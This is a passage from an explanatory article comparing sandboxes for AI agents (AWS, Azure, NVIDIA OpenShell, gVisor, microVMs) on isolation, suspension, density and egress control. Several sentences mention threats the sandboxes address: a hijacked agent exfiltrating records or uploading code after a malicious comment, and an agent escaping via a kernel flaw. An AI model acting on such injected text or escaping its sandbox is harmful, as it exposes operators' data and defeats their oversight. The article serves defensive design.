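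Nitro Sandboxes has two modes on Amazon's container services. Isolated mode protects the instance and its other programs from the sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the instance's administrators. In this mode, the hypervisor certifies exactly what code is in the sandbox, and Amazon's key service releases a decryption key only if the customer approved that code. A bank could use this to let an agent work on records that its own cloud administrators cannot read. It would not stop a hijacked agent from sending those records to someone else.

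AWS charges nothing extra for Nitro Sandboxes. According to InfoQ, though, the feature doesn't give sandboxes direct access to graphics processors and allows at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. An instance with eight virtual processors could therefore hold no more than 40. The machine in the GKE density test also had eight virtual processors and could hold about twice as many gVisor pods, even without swap.

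Customers also lose half the virtual processors on instances with simultaneous multithreading, where each processor core runs two programs at once and AWS counts it as two virtual processors. This is probably to protect against side-channel attacks. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says that different customers' instances never share a core's caches or threads. Most programs should lose less than half their computing power, because two threads on one core rarely do twice the work of one.

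AWS lets customers suspend idle agents in a different product, Lambda MicroVMs, which AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* introduced in June 2026. It also uses Firecracker, keeps a sandbox's memory and disk for up to eight hours, and doesn't charge for computing while the sandbox is suspended. Eight hours is too short for an agent that has to wait for a reviewer from six in the evening until nine the next morning.

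### Azure Container Apps Sandboxes

Microsoft's service does more of what Agent Substrate does. According to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes* website, each sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel, and it starts from an ordinary container image in under a second because Microsoft keeps pools of microVMs ready. Customers create sandboxes through a web page, a command-line tool or a Python program, and don't need to run Kubernetes.

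Customers can have the service suspend a sandbox after a period of inactivity. Memory mode saves the sandbox's memory and disk, so a coding agent gets back its running programs as well as its files. Disk mode saves only the files. An incoming web request can wake the sandbox, and Microsoft says resuming takes less than a second. Customers can also start many copies from one prepared snapshot, much as Agent Substrate starts actors from a golden snapshot.

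The length of the timeout determines how much a customer saves. The example in Microsoft's *Sandbox lifecycle* guide uses 60 seconds. With that setting, a coding agent that waits 20 seconds for each reply from its model would keep running throughout the task and be suspended only after its user stopped responding. When a customer stops a sandbox manually, the guide guarantees only that disk state survives, so customers who also need memory preserved would want to test that case first.

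Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that can allow or block particular sites and add credentials outside the sandbox, as Agent Substrate's egress gateway does. But the service also lets customers put credentials into a sandbox as environment variables, where a hijacked agent could read them.

During the preview, the largest standard size had two processor cores and four gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft. That would be enough for many coding agents, but not for building a very large project.

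Microsoft must supply the machines for the Azure service, so a customer doesn't need to work out how many workers to keep for the morning rush. Microsoft can share the machines among many customers whose busy hours differ. But the customer depends on Microsoft for capacity and isolation and can't move the system to another cloud. InfoQ (2026) drew a similar contrast in June, crediting Google's approach with portability and Azure's with close links to Microsoft's other agent products.

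### NVIDIA OpenShell

NVIDIA announced OpenShell in March 2026 and donated it to the CNCF on 10 November, during KubeCon. CNCF (2026) welcomed it as a Sandbox project, the same stage as gVisor and Agent Substrate. OpenShell's main purpose is to control what an agent may do, such as which files it may change and which services it may contact.

OpenShell isolates agents with three mechanisms, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It restricts file access with Landlock, a Linux feature that limits a program to chosen directories, and system calls with seccomp, which gVisor also uses. A proxy checks each network connection against the operator's rules.

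An operator might let a coding agent change files in its repository, read the installed tools, and contact its model provider and the company's code-hosting site. If a test then tries to delete files outside the repository, the kernel uses Landlock to block the deletion. If a malicious comment causes the agent to try to upload the code to an unapproved server, the proxy blocks the connection. NVIDIA stresses that OpenShell denies access by default and enforces its rules outside the agent's process. Because enforcement doesn't depend on the model's judgment, a prompt that manipulates the model can't override the rules.

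OpenShell's underlying isolation is weaker than gVisor's or a microVM's. NVIDIA's *What is the best open-source runtime for running customer AI agents* (2026) explains that the sandboxes are containers that run in Docker on the operator's servers. The containers share the host kernel, which also enforces the Landlock and seccomp rules. Ecosyste.ms repeats a claim that even a compromised agent can't override these rules, but an agent might be able to if it exploited a kernel flaw through a permitted system call.

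Teams can also connect OpenShell to their own computing systems, model providers and credential stores, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026). NVIDIA and Google are also working on an integration with Agent Substrate. Agent Substrate could then run and suspend the agents, gVisor or Kata could isolate them, and OpenShell could apply the policy.

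The two projects therefore complement each other more than they compete. But both check an agent's outgoing traffic at the network boundary, so an operator who ran both would need to decide which one holds the keys. Barkley described the integration as work in progress, so operators can't yet count on it.

Barkley reports that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that it has received tens of thousands of contributions, but doesn't say how many came from outside NVIDIA. At least one other large company, Red Hat, builds OpenShell images for its own AI platform.

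### The systems compared

In the table, "unknown" means no published source gives a definite answer. Firecracker has no row of its own because it is a component of both AWS products.

| System | Boundary | Hardware needed | Suspends idle agents with memory intact? | Where it runs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Substrate with gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel | No special hardware | Yes | Kubernetes, in a cloud or on the operator's own machines | CNCF projects; Google leads gVisor, and Google and Solo.io maintain Agent Substrate |
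| Agent Substrate with Kata Containers | MicroVM | Access to the processor's virtualization features | Unknown | Kubernetes, on machines with that access | Agent Substrate as above; Kata belongs to the OpenInfra Foundation |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | MicroVM on the Nitro hypervisor | A supported AWS instance | Unknown | AWS | AWS |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | MicroVM | None for the customer to manage | Yes, for up to eight hours | AWS | AWS |
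| Azure Container Apps Sandboxes | MicroVM | None for the customer to manage | Yes | Azure | Microsoft |
| OpenShell with Docker | Container with Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy | No special hardware | Unknown | The operator's own servers or a cloud | CNCF project that NVIDIA started |

### The case for gVisor

gVisor runs well on rented virtual machines, while microVMs there need nested virtualization (one virtual machine inside another). Northflank writes that most cloud virtual machines don't offer this. Where they do, both hypervisors have to take part when the inner guest needs attention, which takes time.

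The usual alternative is a bare-metal instance, a whole physical server without the provider's virtual machine on top. AWS uses them in its guide to running Kata on its Kubernetes service. Bare-metal instances are large and expensive, so a company with a few dozen agents would probably pay for capacity it doesn't need.

This argument is getting weaker on AWS. Nitro Sandboxes needs neither nested virtualization nor a bare-metal instance, and AWS has added nested virtualization to some newer instance types. An E2B employee on Hacker News called the latter change "really big news" for companies that sell microVM sandboxes. The argument still holds for customers of clouds that offer neither option, and for operators who want one setup that works everywhere.

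gVisor's other advantage is density. On the GKE test machine, it fitted at least three times as many pods as Kata did. But suspending idle agents reduces the benefit, because a suspended agent uses no memory on the machine whichever kind of sandbox it had. At Google Cloud's figure of 130 mebibytes per microVM, 10,000 running agents would need about 1,270 gibibytes just for overhead. If only 1,000 were running and the rest were suspended, the overhead would be about 127 gibibytes. gVisor would still be cheaper, but the difference might no longer decide the matter.

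### The case for microVMs

The most practical advantage of microVMs may be that auditors recognise them. gVisor's supporters can reply that recognition is not evidence of better security, and they may be right, but a company can still lose a contract if an auditor rejects gVisor.

MicroVMs also run real Linux, so the features programs need are rarely missing. boxd, which rents out virtual machines for agents, says code in them can run Docker, load kernel modules and restart systemd. An agent that develops device drivers needs to load kernel modules, which gVisor doesn't allow.

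Most coding agents never do this, and gVisor can also run Docker and, experimentally, systemd. Tencent got gVisor to match ordinary containers in its own tests, but it had engineers who could fix a kernel. A small company with an unusual mix of software may find it cheaper to pay for microVMs than to investigate why a build fails only in gVisor.

An operator can use different isolation methods for different agents, because Kubernetes selects the method for each pod and Agent Substrate selects it for each pool of workers. A company could use gVisor for most agents and microVMs for those that need kernel features or have to satisfy an auditor. It could also combine the two. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) favours several layers of defence, including gVisor, with monitoring throughout. Customers who run gVisor on rented virtual machines already have two layers,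 since a program that escaped from gVisor would still be inside the virtual machine. If each virtual machine held only one customer's agents, the program would also have to escape the virtual machine to reach anyone else's.
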